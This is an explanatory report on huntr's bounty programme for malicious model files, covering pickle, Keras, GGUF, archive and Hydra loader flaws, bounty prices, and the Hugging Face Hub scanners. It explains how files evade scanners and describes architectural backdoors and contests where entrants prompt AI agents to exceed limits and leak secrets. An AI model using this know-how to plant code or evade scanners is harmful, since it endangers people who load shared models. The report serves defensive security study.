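# huntr's Model File Vulnerability programme and malicious model formats

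## How a model file can run an attacker's code

huntr is a bug bounty platform, a website that pays independent researchers for reporting security flaws, and since October 2024 its Model File Vulnerability programme has paid for flaws that an attacker can exploit through the files in which people store and share machine-learning models. These files need such a programme because opening one can run an attacker's commands on the computer that opens it, and people routinely download them from strangers.

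A trained model consists mostly of numbers, called weights, together with a structure that specifies its layers, their order, and the arithmetic each performs. While a program is using the model, the weights and structure are in memory as objects. Serialization writes those objects to a file as a string of bytes, and deserialization rebuilds them from the file. The library code that rebuilds them is called the loader. Training can take weeks on expensive hardware, so developers save the trained model and share it. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro et al., 2025) reports that the Hugging Face Hub, the largest public site for sharing models, held over 2.1 million of them.

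### Pickle

Most machine-learning software uses Python, which has its own serialization format, pickle. In comments in the module's source code, Python's developers describe a pickle as a program for a small virtual machine. The machine executes the file's instructions once each, in order, until it reaches a stop instruction. It has no loops, conditions or arithmetic. Instructions add objects to a stack and remove them from it, and the machine keeps objects it will need again in a numbered list. Whatever remains on the stack at the end is the loaded object.

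Numbers, text and lists have instructions of their own. A class from a machine-learning library does not, so to rebuild an object of that class the file has to contain the name of something that can build it. Loading then goes like this:

1. An instruction supplies the name of a module and the name of a function or class inside it. The loader imports the module, if Python has not already done so, and puts the function on the stack.
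2. Further instructions put the function's arguments on the stack, for instance a piece of text.
3. Another instruction takes the function and the arguments off the stack, calls the function, and puts back whatever it returns.
4. The machine moves on to the next instruction.

A legitimate file uses these steps to rebuild a dictionary or an array, but by default the loader accepts any name it finds. An attacker can name a function that passes text to the operating system as a command, and supply the command as the argument. The command runs at step 3, while the loader is still reading the file and before the user has received the model. A single call to the right function is enough, so the machine's lack of loops and conditions doesn't prevent the attack. The attacker doesn't have to put the function itself in the file, because pickle stores functions by name only and the dangerous ones come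 with every installation of Python. The remaining instructions can go on to build a working model, so the user may notice nothing.

The official documentation for Python's *pickle* carries the warning "The pickle module is not secure. Only unpickle data you trust." As early as version 2.3, Python's developers dropped any suggestion that loading an untrusted pickle might be safe.

PyTorch, one of the most widely used machine-learning frameworks, built its file format on pickle. A PyTorch file is normally a ZIP archive with one pickle inside, which describes the objects, and separate entries for the raw numbers. Since version 2.6, PyTorch's *Serialization semantics* explains, the loading function has used the setting `weights_only=True` by default. This setting replaces the ordinary pickle machine with a restricted one, which cannot import anything during loading and can call only the functions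 on a short allowlist, those needed to rebuild tensors (the arrays that hold the weights) and a few basic types. Any other name in the file produces an error. The user can then add the function to the allowlist or switch the restriction off. For old files that contain a whole model object, PyTorch's developers recommend switching it off.

The new default has closed security holes in other software that uses PyTorch. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-1839* (a CVE number identifies a publicly recorded vulnerability) describes a flaw in Transformers, Hugging Face's library for running models, where one routine loaded saved files without turning on the restriction. The flaw mainly affects systems with PyTorch older than 2.6, because newer versions apply the restriction by default. But the restricted machine has bugs of its own. GitLab's *CVE-2025-32434* (2025) records a way to run commands despite the setting.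 OSV's *PyTorch Vulnerable to Remote Code Execution via Untrusted Checkpoint Files* (2026) records another flaw, fixed in PyTorch 2.10.0, in which the restricted machine failed to check some instructions properly and a crafted file could corrupt memory. PyTorch's *torch.load*, the reference page for the loading function, still warns users never to load data from an untrusted source.

### Formats that avoid pickle

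One defence is to store a description of the model instead of a program. Digregorio and colleagues call formats that do this data-based, and call pickle code-based. A data-based format describes the model in something like JSON, a plain-text notation for names and values that contains no instructions. Several frameworks have adopted such formats, but their loaders have still run attackers' code, for largely unrelated reasons.

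**Code stored as part of the model.** Keras, a framework closely tied to Google's TensorFlow, saves a model as a ZIP archive in which a JSON file lists the layers. For an ordinary layer, the file needs only the name and settings, because the Keras library already contains the code that performs the layer's arithmetic. A Lambda layer, however, can use any Python function the model's author chooses. Another user's copy of Keras doesn't have that function, so Keras saves it in the JSON as compiled Python code written out as text. When Keras loaded the model, it turned the text back into a function, and an attacker's code could run. huntr's *Hunting Vulnerabilities in Keras Model Deserialization* treats this as the classic Keras exploit. Keras now has a "safe mode", on by default, that blocks it from rebuilding these stored functions.

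Digregorio and colleagues found several ways to bypass safe mode. A model file did not need to contain code, because it could name functions already on the victim's machine. At first, these could come from any Python module (CVE-2025-1550). After Keras limited imports to its own packages, a file could still name functions in Keras's internal utilities. With Keras's older file format, the loader accepted the safe-mode setting but silently ignored it until version 3.11.3. When the researchers reported this, Google's security team replied that it would no longer treat safe mode as a security boundary, though the Keras maintainers went on to fix the problem. The researchers also found three flaws in Skops, a format for models made with the scikit-learn library that its developers present as a secure alternative to pickle.

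GGUF is a binary format for distributing language models such as Llama 2. It contains no Python, and its loader, part of the GGML library, never looks up a function by name. huntr's *GGUF File Format Vulnerabilities* describes a different weakness in the loader, found by a researcher known as retr0reg. The header at the start of a GGUF file gives the number of key-value pairs that follow, such as the model's name and settings. The loader multiplied that number by the size of one pair to work out how much memory to reserve, without checking whether the number was plausible.

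Computers store sizes in a fixed number of digits, and a product that is too large wraps around to a small one, like a car's odometer passing its last number. Suppose sizes had only three decimal digits and each pair took 4 bytes. If a header listed 251 pairs, they would need 1,004 bytes, but the computer would keep only the last three digits and the loader would reserve 4 bytes. The loader would then keep writing pairs past the end of the reserved space, over whatever lay next to it in memory. Programmers call this a heap overflow. An attacker who controls what is written there may be able to take over the program if it later uses that memory to decide what to do next. retr0reg found the same mistake in how the loader handles text lengths and the number of tensors. Getting from corrupted memory to running chosen commands is harder than anything in pickle and depends on the victim's system,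 so this kind of flaw is less dependable for an attacker than a malicious pickle.

**An archive entry can unpack outside its folder.** Many model files, including those of Keras, PyTorch and NVIDIA's NeMo, are ZIP or TAR archives with an unfamiliar extension. Each entry in an archive has a path, and a loader that doesn't check the path will write the entry wherever it leads. The path can point outside the destination folder or pass through a symbolic link, which is a shortcut on disk to another location. This lets an attacker write a file of their choosing elsewhere on the victim's disk. huntr's *Pivoting Archive Slip Bugs into High-Value AI/ML Bounties* presents this as a first step towards code execution, for instance by overwriting a configuration file that another program later uses.

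Model files also carry metadata, including settings that a library may use to decide which software components to assemble. In January 2026, Unit 42 reported that three open-source libraries did this in a way that let a model file run arbitrary code: NVIDIA's NeMo; Salesforce's Uni2TS, which runs time-series forecasting models; and FlexTok, an image-processing library from Apple and the Swiss university EPFL. Unit 42 is the threat research group of Palo Alto Networks, which has owned huntr since it bought huntr's parent company, Protect AI, in July 2025.

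All three libraries passed settings from the model to Hydra, a configuration tool that Meta maintains. Hydra takes the name of a target and some arguments, finds the target, and calls it. The libraries used Hydra to create objects of their own classes. But Hydra's function accepts the name of anything that Python can call, including the built-in functions that execute text as code, and none of the libraries checked the name first. In effect, a text file could trigger steps 1 to 3 of the pickle machine. In NeMo, the call took place before the library began to build the model, and the weakness had existed since at least 2020. More than 700 models on the Hub used NeMo's format in January 2026.

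Palo Alto Networks notified the developers in April 2025. The FlexTok team changed its code in June, Salesforce released a fix on July 31 (CVE-2026-22584), and NVIDIA fixed NeMo in version 2.3.2 (CVE-2025-23304). All three now compare the target with an allowlist. NeMo also imports the target and checks the object itself, because a trusted package may contain a reference to a dangerous function defined elsewhere. Hydra's maintainers added a warning to their documentation and a denylist of dangerous functions. They describe the denylist as incomplete, and it had not reached a release by January 2026.

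Unit 42 had seen no attacks that used these flaws as of December 2025. It credits the discovery to Prisma AIRS, a security product that Palo Alto Networks sells, so the company has an interest in the problem looking large. But NVIDIA and Salesforce both acknowledged the flaws, and both CVE records rate them as high severity. Unit 42 counted over a hundred Python libraries in use by models on the Hub, almost 50 of which use Hydra "in some manner", but it is unclear how many of those pass Hydra unchecked settings from a stranger's file. *New Vulnerabilities in NVIDIA NeMo and Meta PyTorch Enable Full System Compromise* (Cherny, 2026) reports a further flaw in NeMo that ran code when a user imported a malicious model.

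### Design, bug and backdoor

The phrase "malicious format" runs together three situations that call for different remedies.

Some formats execute code by design. Pickle does, and TensorFlow's developers describe their own SavedModel format as insecure for untrusted models. The plainest case is llamafile, which packs a language model and the program that runs it into a single executable file. retr0reg showed that an attacker could insert commands into the parts of a llamafile that stay the same from one model to the next. huntr passed the finding to Mozilla, but the lead developer did not consider it a vulnerability, according to huntr's *A Technical Deep Dive*. That position is fair, since anyone who runs a stranger's program is running the stranger's code. There is no mistake to patch, so users can only decide whom to trust, restrict the loader as PyTorch did, or have the file inspected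 before they open it. huntr uses the word "vulnerability" more loosely than the developer does. The worked example of a Model File Vulnerability in its *Don’t Trust Your Model* is a PyTorch pickle that runs a command on loading, which Python's documentation says a pickle can do.

A loader bug is a mistake in software that was only supposed to read data. Examples include the GGUF counts, the escaping archive entries and the unchecked Hydra targets. Once maintainers fix such a bug, the same file can at worst cause an error, but people running old versions remain at risk. Keras files can run code through a feature, Lambda layers that contain code, or by getting code past safe mode, which counted as exploiting a bug until Google's security team stopped treating safe mode as a security boundary.

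An architectural backdoor sits in the model's computation graph, the series of operations that turns an input into an output, and requires neither stored Python code nor a faulty loader. An attacker adds operations that detect a trigger, such as a particular pattern in an image, and alter the answer when it appears. The model loads correctly and behaves normally on other inputs. The damage occurs when the model is used, and usually affects its answers rather than the computer, so huntr lists backdoors and output manipulation separately from code execution at load time. Updating the loader does not help, and a search for the names of dangerous functions finds none, because the added operations are ordinary arithmetic and comparisons. TensorFlow is an exception because its graphs can include operations that access files. Digregorio and colleagues cite work by Zhu and colleagues in which TensorFlow's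 own functions gave a model access to files and the network while it was running.

### What safetensors removes

Hugging Face created the safetensors format so that model files would not store code. A safetensors file consists of a JSON header of at most 100 megabytes, which describes the tensors, followed by the raw numbers. The format has no instruction for calling a function and no field that the loader would read as one. According to Hugging Face's *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation* (2026), safetensors is now the default format for distributing models on the Hub.

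EleutherAI, a research group, helped organise an outside audit of the safetensors library with Hugging Face and Stability AI. Trail of Bits' *EleutherAI Security Assessment* (2023) lists ten findings, none of high severity. The most notable was that the library did not check the header closely enough against the size of the data, so an attacker could append material to produce a file valid in two formats at once. EleutherAI's *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default* reports that the auditors found no critical flaw leading to arbitrary code execution, and that the developers fixed the two-format problem.

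The safetensors format achieves this by leaving out the model's structure, which has to come from Python code the user already has or from a configuration file that travels with the weights. Uni2TS worked only with safetensors files, but a setting in the accompanying configuration file could run code. FlexTok could read its settings from the metadata field in the safetensors header. In both libraries, the safetensors reader worked correctly, but the code that used its output ran the attacker's text.

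Hugging Face's Transformers library had a similar flaw. Its `trust_remote_code=False` setting is meant to stop a downloaded model from running its own code. Pluto Security's *Unauthenticated remote code execution in HuggingFace transformers via config injection* describes how an attacker could bypass the setting by pointing one field in a model's configuration file to their own repository on the Hub. The library would then fetch and run code from that repository without a warning. The flaw was present from August 2025 until version 5.3.0 in March 2026. SiliconANGLE's *Critical Hugging Face Transformers flaw ran attacker code* (2026) reports Pluto's estimate that users downloaded the vulnerable versions 232 million times. The number of exposed machines was well below that, because automated systems download the same package repeatedly and the attack worked only where the optional kernels package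 was also installed. GCVE's *CVE-2026-4372* (2026), the public record of the flaw, lists huntr's security address as the source.

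## What the bounty programme pays for

Adam Nygate founded huntr in 2020 as a bounty site for open-source software in general. In August 2023, Protect AI, then an independent security company in Seattle, announced that it had bought the site and would limit it to machine-learning software. Protect AI launched the Model File Vulnerability programme in October 2024, when it also began scanning the Hugging Face Hub. Palo Alto Networks completed its purchase of Protect AI on July 22, 2025 (Palo Alto Networks, 2025). Its documentation, *Reporting New Threats*, describes huntr's researchers as a source of findings for the model scanner in Prisma AIRS. The programme has therefore always belonged to a company that sells a scanner for model files, which helps explain what the programme pays for.

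huntr's *Submit a Model Format vulnerability*, the programme's own page, defines its target as a security flaw that arises from the way a file format stores or serializes a model. It names two broad categories, deserialization flaws and backdoors. huntr accepts every model format and invites reports that fit neither category. In March 2026, almost a year and a half after the launch, the page still carried a "beta" label.

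### From report to payment

huntr's *Participation Guidelines*, in a version from September 2025, set out the route for reports on open-source code. A researcher fills in a form and supplies a proof of concept, a working demonstration of the flaw. At first only the researcher, huntr's administrators and the maintainers they contact can read the report. huntr invites the maintainers of the affected software to confirm or reject it, and its own team decides within 45 days if they don't respond. A confirmed report earns the researcher a bounty and, where appropriate, a CVE number, and whoever fixes the flaw can earn a bounty too. huntr queues the report for publication 90 days after the researcher submitted it, though maintainers can ask for longer. Payments go out once a month.

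huntr aims to review model-file reports within the same 45 days, but it commits itself to much less after that. The beta page warns researchers that huntr cannot yet confirm whether a flaw will receive a CVE number or when the public will learn of it. This falls short of a rule that model-file reports stay private, and at least one flaw that huntr's researchers reported, CVE-2025-1550 in Keras, is now public. But there is no counterpart to the 90-day clock.

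Huntr's *Participation Terms*, in force by June 2026, also bar researchers from disclosing a submission to any third party. Anyone who posts one elsewhere without written approval forfeits the prize. Palo Alto Networks may share the report with anyone. Researchers permanently and exclusively assign the company their intellectual property in the report, including any code they wrote. They keep a right to use the work for non-commercial research and education, although it is hard to see how they could publish that research without disclosing the submission. Prizes are at the company's discretion, its decisions are final, and payment can take up to two months.

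How much the secrecy matters depends on the flaw. If a report describes a new way to misuse pickle, there may be no maintainer who could fix anything, and publication would help attackers as well as rival scanner makers. If it describes a bug in a loader, the loader's maintainers need to know, and until they release a fix, only users whose scanner already recognises the attack have any protection. The terms allow huntr to pass reports to maintainers but set no deadline for doing so.

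### Prices

huntr has advertised different prices on different pages. On the beta page, as it stood in March 2026, it offered up to $1,500 for a flaw in pickle files and up to $3,000 for one in any other format. It called the final amounts "subjective", because it was still working out a system for pricing these flaws, and said they would depend on severity and impact. An undated post by huntr describes model-format flaws as its highest-paid bounties, at up to double the previous rate.

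By May 24, 2026, huntr had a list of 56 formats with a price for each. Seven stood at $4,000:

- safetensors and GGUF;
- Keras's current format and TensorFlow's SavedModel;
- ONNX, a format for moving models between frameworks;
- TensorRT, which NVIDIA designed for running models quickly on its own chips;
- Joblib, the format of a Python library for saving large arrays.

The other 49, including pickle, were listed at $1,500. Two months earlier, the beta page had offered twice that for a flaw in NeMo's format. But on June 8, huntr's page for choosing a report type still advertised up to $3,000 for model files, and one huntr post on PyTorch gives both $3,000 and $4,000 as the maximum. The May list is the most detailed of these sources, and the $3,000 figures may be out of date.

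The scope is a little narrower than 56 separate model formats, because seven of the entries are versions or packagings of PyTorch's format and others, such as CSV, JSON and ZIP, are general file types that machine-learning software also uses. The list was still growing, and huntr had added OpenVINO, MessagePack, Flax and JAX in the month before.

The May list also priced flaws in the code of machine-learning libraries, none of them above $1,500. For several pieces of software it gave one price for the file format and another for the library:

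| Software | Flaw in the file format | Flaw in the library's code |
|---|---|---|
| Keras | $4,000 | $1,500 |
| ONNX | $4,000 | $1,500 |
| TensorRT | $4,000 | $1,500 |
| Joblib | $4,000 | $1,200 |
| PyTorch (ZIP archive) | $1,500 | $1,500 |

Many model-file flaws are bugs in a library's loader, so a researcher could plausibly describe the same bug as a flaw in the model file or in the library. For Keras, describing it as a model-file flaw could earn $2,500 more.

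### What earns the most

In its post on archive bugs, huntr ranks three kinds of finding as most valuable: code that runs when a file is loaded because of something in its header or metadata, backdoors and other manipulation of a model's output, and files that get past huntr's own scanners. It ranks lower archive traversal, bugs that take effect only after the user imports additional software, and denial of service in which an oversized tensor exhausts the victim's memory. Huntr also ranks submissions by format, with safetensors, GGUF, Keras and Joblib in the upper group and pickle and obscure formats in the lower one.

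Users' expectations explain part of this ranking. People open safetensors and GGUF files with less caution because those formats contain no program, so a flaw in one of them defeats a protection that people rely on and that pickle never offered. But expectations can't explain all of it, because the $4,000 list includes Joblib, which uses pickle internally, and SavedModel, which TensorFlow's developers describe as insecure for untrusted models. huntr has not explained how it chose the seven.

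The payout also depends on what huntr's scanner already detects. In its post, huntr offers a bounty for anything the scanner can't see. The scanner now catches simple forms of archive traversal, and huntr describes the technique on its own as "basically dead for bounty purposes". It still pays well for traversal that leads to something else, such as code execution on loading.

Bounty size is therefore a poor guide to danger. A plain malicious pickle can do as much damage to a victim as a flaw in safetensors could, and it is much easier to make. But huntr pays less for it, and the owner of a scanner that already looks for such files learns very little from it.

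### Two apparent contradictions

Two rules in huntr's September 2025 guidelines for code reports seem to conflict with this. Under the first, huntr usually marks a report as "informational" if it shows only that a library on the user's own machine will load pickle files. The exception is a library with a built-in server that lets remote users upload a pickle, because an attacker can then run code without persuading anyone to open a file. The model-file programme, however, pays up to $1,500 for flaws in pickle files.

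The difference makes sense given who would act on the report. A maintainer whose library loads pickles can't repair pickle. Many maintainers are also volunteers, and huntr says it has a responsibility not to overwhelm them with low-quality reports. A company with a scanner can use a report to add a newly discovered dangerous function to its checks. The beta page does not specify how new a pickle attack must be to earn anything.

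The second rule excludes flaws in any product, service or repository that Protect AI owns or maintains, and refers researchers to Protect AI's separate disclosure policies. Yet huntr ranks evasion of Protect AI's scanners among the most valuable findings. The rule probably excludes attacks on a scanner itself but not model files that get past it. For example, breaking into the servers that run Guardian, Protect AI's commercial scanner, would reveal a flaw in a product, whereas a model file that Guardian passed as safe, and that ran code on loading, would be an attack on the people who load the file.

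That distinction is unclear when a file evades a scanner because of a bug in the scanner's own code. Protect AI maintains its free scanner, ModelScan, as an open-source repository, so a report of a bug in it would fall under the exclusion, but a model file that exploited the same bug would seem to qualify for a bounty. The guidelines don't address this case, even though huntr recommends the ModelScan repository to participants as a source of "inspiration and guidance".

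### What researchers sent in

By April 2025, six months after the launch, the programme had received more than 200 reports, according to Protect AI's *4M Models Scanned*. The company said its teams had worked through them and incorporated them into Guardian. It did not say how many were valid, how many were duplicates, or how much it had paid. Protect AI said huntr's community had over 17,000 researchers, so at most about 1% of them had submitted a model-file report.

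From these reports and other research, Protect AI drew four common themes.

**Attacks through installed libraries.** The file calls functions from libraries already on the victim's machine, as in the Keras bypasses. Protect AI compares this to the "drive-by downloads" that once infected web browsers through common add-ons such as Java and Flash. An attack that works through PyTorch endangers far more machines than one that needs an obscure package, because more people have PyTorch installed.

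Attackers can hide a payload from scanners that read only a file's outer layer by compressing it, encoding it, or serializing it a second time inside another object. Joblib makes this easier because it loads compressed files directly. Keras and NeMo files can contain other model files, each with the weaknesses of its own format. Protect AI also groups archive traversal with hidden payloads, and expects most traversal bugs to cause no more than denial of service.

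Frameworks' extension features let users add their own layers, depend on outside code, and choose components through a configuration file. Each of these gives a model file some influence over what code runs. Protect AI's example is CVE-2025-1550, one of the ways to bypass Keras's safe mode.

Some researchers chained techniques together, for instance by combining a hidden payload with an extension feature that would eventually run it. Each part can look harmless by itself, so a scanner that judges the parts separately may pass all of them. Protect AI argues that a defence has to examine every part of the chain.

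The fourth theme is largely a combination of the other three, and Protect AI gave no breakdown of the reports by theme. None of the four themes concerns backdoors, although backdoors are one of the programme's two categories and earn some of its higher bounties. Protect AI extended Guardian's detection of architectural backdoors to TensorFlow in the same period, but did not say whether a huntr report had prompted this.

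### The move to contests

In June 2026 huntr ended its bounties for open-source code. It announced in *Stop Writing Reports, Start Breaking AI* that timed contests would replace them from June 12. huntr would accept new code reports until June 30 and process those in the queue until July 31. Any report not processed by then would stay private and earn nothing.

The contests have little in common with the search for flaws in model files. Participants use prompts to try to make an AI agent break its rules in a closed test environment, and learn at once from an automatic check whether they have succeeded. In huntr's *Hack AskNova* (2026), which closed on July 12, the agent was a stock-trading assistant. Participants had to make it exceed a borrowing limit, sell shares the user did not own, and reveal another customer's trades. huntr's *Inside Job* (2026), with a closing date of September 14,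 offered $15,000 for extracting internal tool names and a stored secret from three assistants, with $4,800 for the shortest successful prompts and $10,200 for the 30 highest scorers on a points table. huntr banned automated tools in both contests.

huntr's stated reason for the change is the burden of triage, the work of sorting valid reports from invalid ones. It wanted to relieve the maintainers of open-source projects of that work, and researchers of the long wait for a verdict. In a contest, huntr controls the environment and can decide for itself what counts as a valid exploit.

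At least one large group of maintainers had complained about the burden. The Apache Software Foundation stopped accepting reports through huntr because "the volume exploded and the quality imploded", according to its undated notice *huntr.com discontinued*, which was online by June 2026. By then, most reports Apache received by any route involved some use of language models, and those from huntr seemed especially careless. Apache had told huntr about the problem and received no reply. huntr's announcement does not mention Apache.

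huntr kept the model-file programme after the change but plans to turn it into contests too, and has not said what those would involve. In the existing contests, huntr sets the objectives in advance and pays by rank, so a successful attack can earn nothing if enough other people do better. In the model-file programme, huntr does not rank submissions, and it invites kinds of attack it has not yet thought of.

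huntr's assurances about the programme weakened over the summer. In the version of its FAQ online on June 9, 2026, huntr wrote that the programme was "sticking around" and would "eventually" become a contest. It promised the community "ample notice" of any change and undertook to process all pending reports before the transition. By August 25, huntr had rewritten the answer. The programme was now "staying put whilst we see the results of the launch" and remained open "at this time". The word "eventually" had gone, and so had both promises. Researchers whose code reports were still in the queue on July 31 had already lost any chance of payment, and the new wording gives those with pending model-file reports no assurance that they would fare better.

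## How reports become scans on the Hugging Face Hub

A valid model-file report gives Protect AI something new to look for in other people's files. The company has two static scanners, the free ModelScan and the commercial Guardian, which inspect files without loading them. Guardian is the one that scans the Hugging Face Hub, and Protect AI updates it with findings from huntr's researchers.

### ModelScan

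A malicious pickle attacks as it loads, so a scanner has to work out what the file would do without letting it run. ModelScan does this in five steps:

1. It identifies the file's format, mainly from the extension, and skips formats it doesn't support.
2. It reads the file's bytes as plain data. With a pickle, it goes through the instructions in order but executes none of them.
3. It extracts the names of the functions that those instructions would import. In a TensorFlow SavedModel, which stores a computation graph, it extracts the names of the graph's operators.
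4. It compares the names with a denylist of functions and operators known to be dangerous.
5. It rates each match as low, medium, high or critical, and prints a report.

In *ModelScan*, a post for the SANS Internet Storm Center, McRee (2025) tested the scanner of the same name on a PyTorch model that classifies the sentiment of text. ModelScan found no issues in the clean file. McRee then inserted a command that displayed the user's Google Cloud credentials. The altered model ran the command and still made its prediction, and ModelScan flagged the call to the operating system as critical. McRee had adapted one of ModelScan's own example notebooks, so the test confirms that the tool works as designed but doesn't show how well it detects attacks designed to evade it.

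ModelScan uses a denylist to identify what a file could do, but the user has to judge why the file was built that way. Protect AI's *ModelScan*, the tool's documentation, describes a TensorFlow model with operators that read and write files, which an attacker could use to copy someone's Amazon cloud credentials. Protect AI advises against using that model, but accepts that data scientists sometimes embed code to make their work easier to reproduce. It tells users to ask a model's author about anything the scanner finds.

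In *Announcing ModelScan*, Protect AI thanks Matthieu Maitre, whose earlier tool picklescan "heavily inspired" ModelScan. Picklescan handles pickle files, and ModelScan extended the method to SavedModel and to Keras's current and older formats. It also reads Joblib and other formats related to pickle. Its list of supported formats leaves out safetensors, GGUF, ONNX and TensorRT, four of the seven formats for which huntr pays most. ModelScan's current release in May 2026 was 0.8.8.

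### What Guardian adds

Protect AI launched Guardian on January 24, 2024, five months after announcing its purchase of huntr. Axios' *New tool will scan AI models for malware* describes Guardian as a product built on ModelScan that scans models from download sites before they reach a company's staff. If it finds a problem, it blocks the download and explains why. It can also enforce a company's own rules, such as those on how a model's makers collected their data. Protect AI already planned to use huntr to decide what Guardian should look for.

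Guardian covers many more formats than ModelScan. An October 2025 version of Palo Alto Networks' *Supported Model Formats* includes the four that ModelScan lacks, along with OpenVINO, NumPy arrays and formats for Huawei and Rockchip chips. It omits Skops, the scikit-learn format. The list does not specify what the scanner checks in each format, and a format such as GGUF, whose known flaws are in how a loader handles numbers, needs different checks from pickle.

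Guardian also opens archives inside other archives and examines compressed contents, which is a direct answer to the hidden payloads that huntr's researchers had reported. In the programme's first six months, Protect AI added four detection modules. They look for:

- archive entries that can write to the user's disk when the model loads;
- suspicious code in Joblib files;
- architectural backdoors in SavedModel files;
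- llamafiles that can run malicious code while the model is in use.

Protect AI has not matched these modules to particular reports, but the llamafile module covers the kind of attack that retr0reg demonstrated. Llamafile's lead developer declined to treat this kind of attack as a vulnerability. With no fix coming from the developer, a scanner was the obvious place to act on such a finding.

Guardian has a rule for Keras models that uses an allowlist rather than a denylist. Palo Alto Networks' *Understanding Model Threats* explains that the rule, PAIT-KERAS-301, compares every layer in a model with the names of Keras's standard layers and flags any that does not match. It can therefore catch an attack that nobody has yet described, but it also flags harmless custom layers.

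Guardian is now part of Palo Alto Networks' Prisma AIRS. By July 2026, the company was selling the scanner as "AI Supply Chain Security", and the scanner also examined agent skills, add-ons that give AI agents new abilities. As of September 2026, the company's online documentation listed two possible outcomes for a customer's scan, allowed or blocked. Customers set the policies that determine the outcome, and they can scan private models on their own machines without sending the files to the company.

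### What a user of the Hub sees

Protect AI and Hugging Face announced their partnership in October 2024, when the Hub held over a million models. When someone uploads files to a public repository, Guardian scans them automatically, alongside Hugging Face's own checks. Hugging Face redesigned its pages to show results from several scanners, according to its *Third-party scanner* page on Protect AI. A label on a model's page links to a full report in Insights DB, a public database that Protect AI launched with the partnership (Protect AI, 2024).

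Each report in Insights DB gives the date of the last scan and groups any findings under three headings: deserialization threats, which take effect when the model is loaded; backdoor threats; and runtime threats, which take effect when someone uses the model. Every finding has a code, a one-line description and a result. Palo Alto Networks classes models as Safe, Suspicious or Unsafe, and lets anyone dispute a finding. The reports also include an invitation to submit new threats for a bounty to huntr, whose programme supplies the database.

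The "Unsafe" label warns users but doesn't stop them from downloading a model. Protect AI reserves automatic blocking for Guardian's customers. Ian Swanson, then Protect AI's chief executive, told Axios in January 2024 that repositories don't typically remove a model even after detecting a security problem.

Guardian probably handles most of the Hub's requests by looking up earlier scan results. Protect AI reported 226 million requests from Hugging Face in the 30 days to April 1, 2025, answered in 7.94 milliseconds. There were about 50 times as many requests in that period as model versions scanned since the partnership began. The response time was also much shorter than a typical scan with ModelScan, which Protect AI describes as fast but which takes seconds for most models.

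Guardian is one of several scanners on the Hub:

- Hugging Face uses picklescan to list the functions that a pickle would import, and Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* describes how the Hub displays that list to users.
- ClamAV, a general antivirus engine, looks for known malware. Under an agreement with Hugging Face, Cisco undertook to scan every public file with an updated version.
- JFrog, a software security company, analyses any code it finds in a model file to judge whether the code is malicious.
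- VirusTotal, which collects the verdicts of many antivirus products, joined in October 2025. VirusTotal (2025) also said it was adding support for picklescan and ModelScan, so its verdicts may come to overlap with those of the other scanners.

JFrog and Protect AI disagree about what a scanner should report. According to Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner* page on JFrog, JFrog aims for fewer false alarms, since code inside a model is often harmless. When JFrog announced its own partnership with the Hub, it pointed to a harmless test pickle that the Hub's existing scanners had marked "Unsafe", although the file was named to indicate that any detection would be a false positive. Protect AI argues that a scanner should flag the ability to run code, whatever the code seems to do, because attackers can disguise a payload as innocent code.

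The Hub shows the most severe of the scanners' verdicts. Digregorio and colleagues established this in 2025, before VirusTotal joined, by uploading test files with Hugging Face's permission. The rule helps when only one scanner recognises an attack, but it also lets the most sensitive scanner determine the label. Protect AI rated a Keras model with a Lambda layer that did nothing as "Suspicious", while JFrog, despite its aim, rated it "Unsafe", so the Hub labelled it "Unsafe".

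The Hub can label a file "Safe" even when no scanner can read it. Digregorio and colleagues uploaded two malicious Skops files, and the Hub labelled both "Safe" after Protect AI's scanner returned "No issue" and JFrog's returned "not a model". The Hub's final label did not distinguish a clean scan from an unsupported file. ModelScan's command-line tool does, giving one exit code for a clean scan and another when it has received no supported files.

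The arrangement continued after the sale of Protect AI. Insights DB moved to Palo Alto Networks' website, where *abdelac / FakeImageModelKeras* records a scan on April 17, 2026. The menu of Hugging Face's *Hub documentation* still listed Protect AI and JFrog in late July 2026, a year after the sale closed.

### One flaw from report to fix

Protect AI cites CVE-2025-1550, a bypass of Keras's safe mode, as an example of its system working. A Keras file lists each layer's name, the module it comes from and its inputs. Keras looked up each name without checking that it belonged to a layer, then connected the layers by calling each one on its inputs. If a file named an ordinary Python function, Keras called that function with arguments from the same file, so an attacker could run a command while the model was loading. Safe mode blocked Python code stored in the file, but it did not stop this attack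 because the file only named an existing function.

In *Inside CVE-2025-1550*, Akçam describes finding the flaw while looking for a first target in huntr's model-file programme. Akçam could name any function but also needed to control its arguments, and the routine that connects the layers allowed this. The attack worked without a complete model file, because having Keras rebuild the model's structure from its JSON description alone was enough to run the code.

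The dates on record are these:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| October 19, 2024 | Guardian applies rule PAIT-KERAS-301 to a Keras model on the Hub |
| January 11, 2025 | The same rule marks a test upload "Unsafe" |
| February 21, 2025 | Google reserves the CVE number |
| March 4, 2025 | The Keras developers release version 3.9, with a fix |
| March 11, 2025 | Google publishes the CVE record |
| April 14, 2025 | Protect AI says Guardian had alerted users before disclosure |
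| August 12, 2025 | GitHub publishes an advisory on a way around the fix |

Sources credit different people with finding the flaw. The official record, MITRE's *CVE-2025-1550* (2025), names Gabriele Digregorio as the only reporter. Digregorio, of the Politecnico di Milano, is the first author of the study that tested the Hub's scanners, and that study presents the flaw as the team's discovery. huntr's introduction to Akçam's post says Akçam found it "before Google even filed" the CVE, and Protect AI says the huntr community reported it to the company.

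Both accounts can be true, since separate researchers often find the same flaw. JFrog's *Is TensorFlow Keras “Safe Mode” Actually Safe?* (2025) describes a closely related attack through Lambda layers, which JFrog and the researcher Peng Zhou had independently reported to Keras. But huntr gives no date for Akçam's report and does not mention passing it to Google. On the public evidence, the fix resulted from Digregorio's disclosure, and Akçam's report went to the owner of a scanner.

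Protect AI's claim that Guardian alerted Hub users before disclosure is plausible. When Digregorio and colleagues uploaded their exploit, it triggered PAIT-KERAS-301, because it used a function from outside Keras, which is not a standard Keras layer. They had expected a detection, since Protect AI had announced new checks after the CVE came out and cited it as an example. But the rule predates the CVE. Palo Alto Networks' *SSI-DNN / keras_yolov8n_640x640_pp* shows it in a scan from October 2024, the month huntr's programme opened. Protect AI's *tulayaka / test-x2* shows it two months before the CVE record appeared, although the contents of that test file are unknown. A malicious file of this kind would therefore probably have triggered a warning before the flaw was public.

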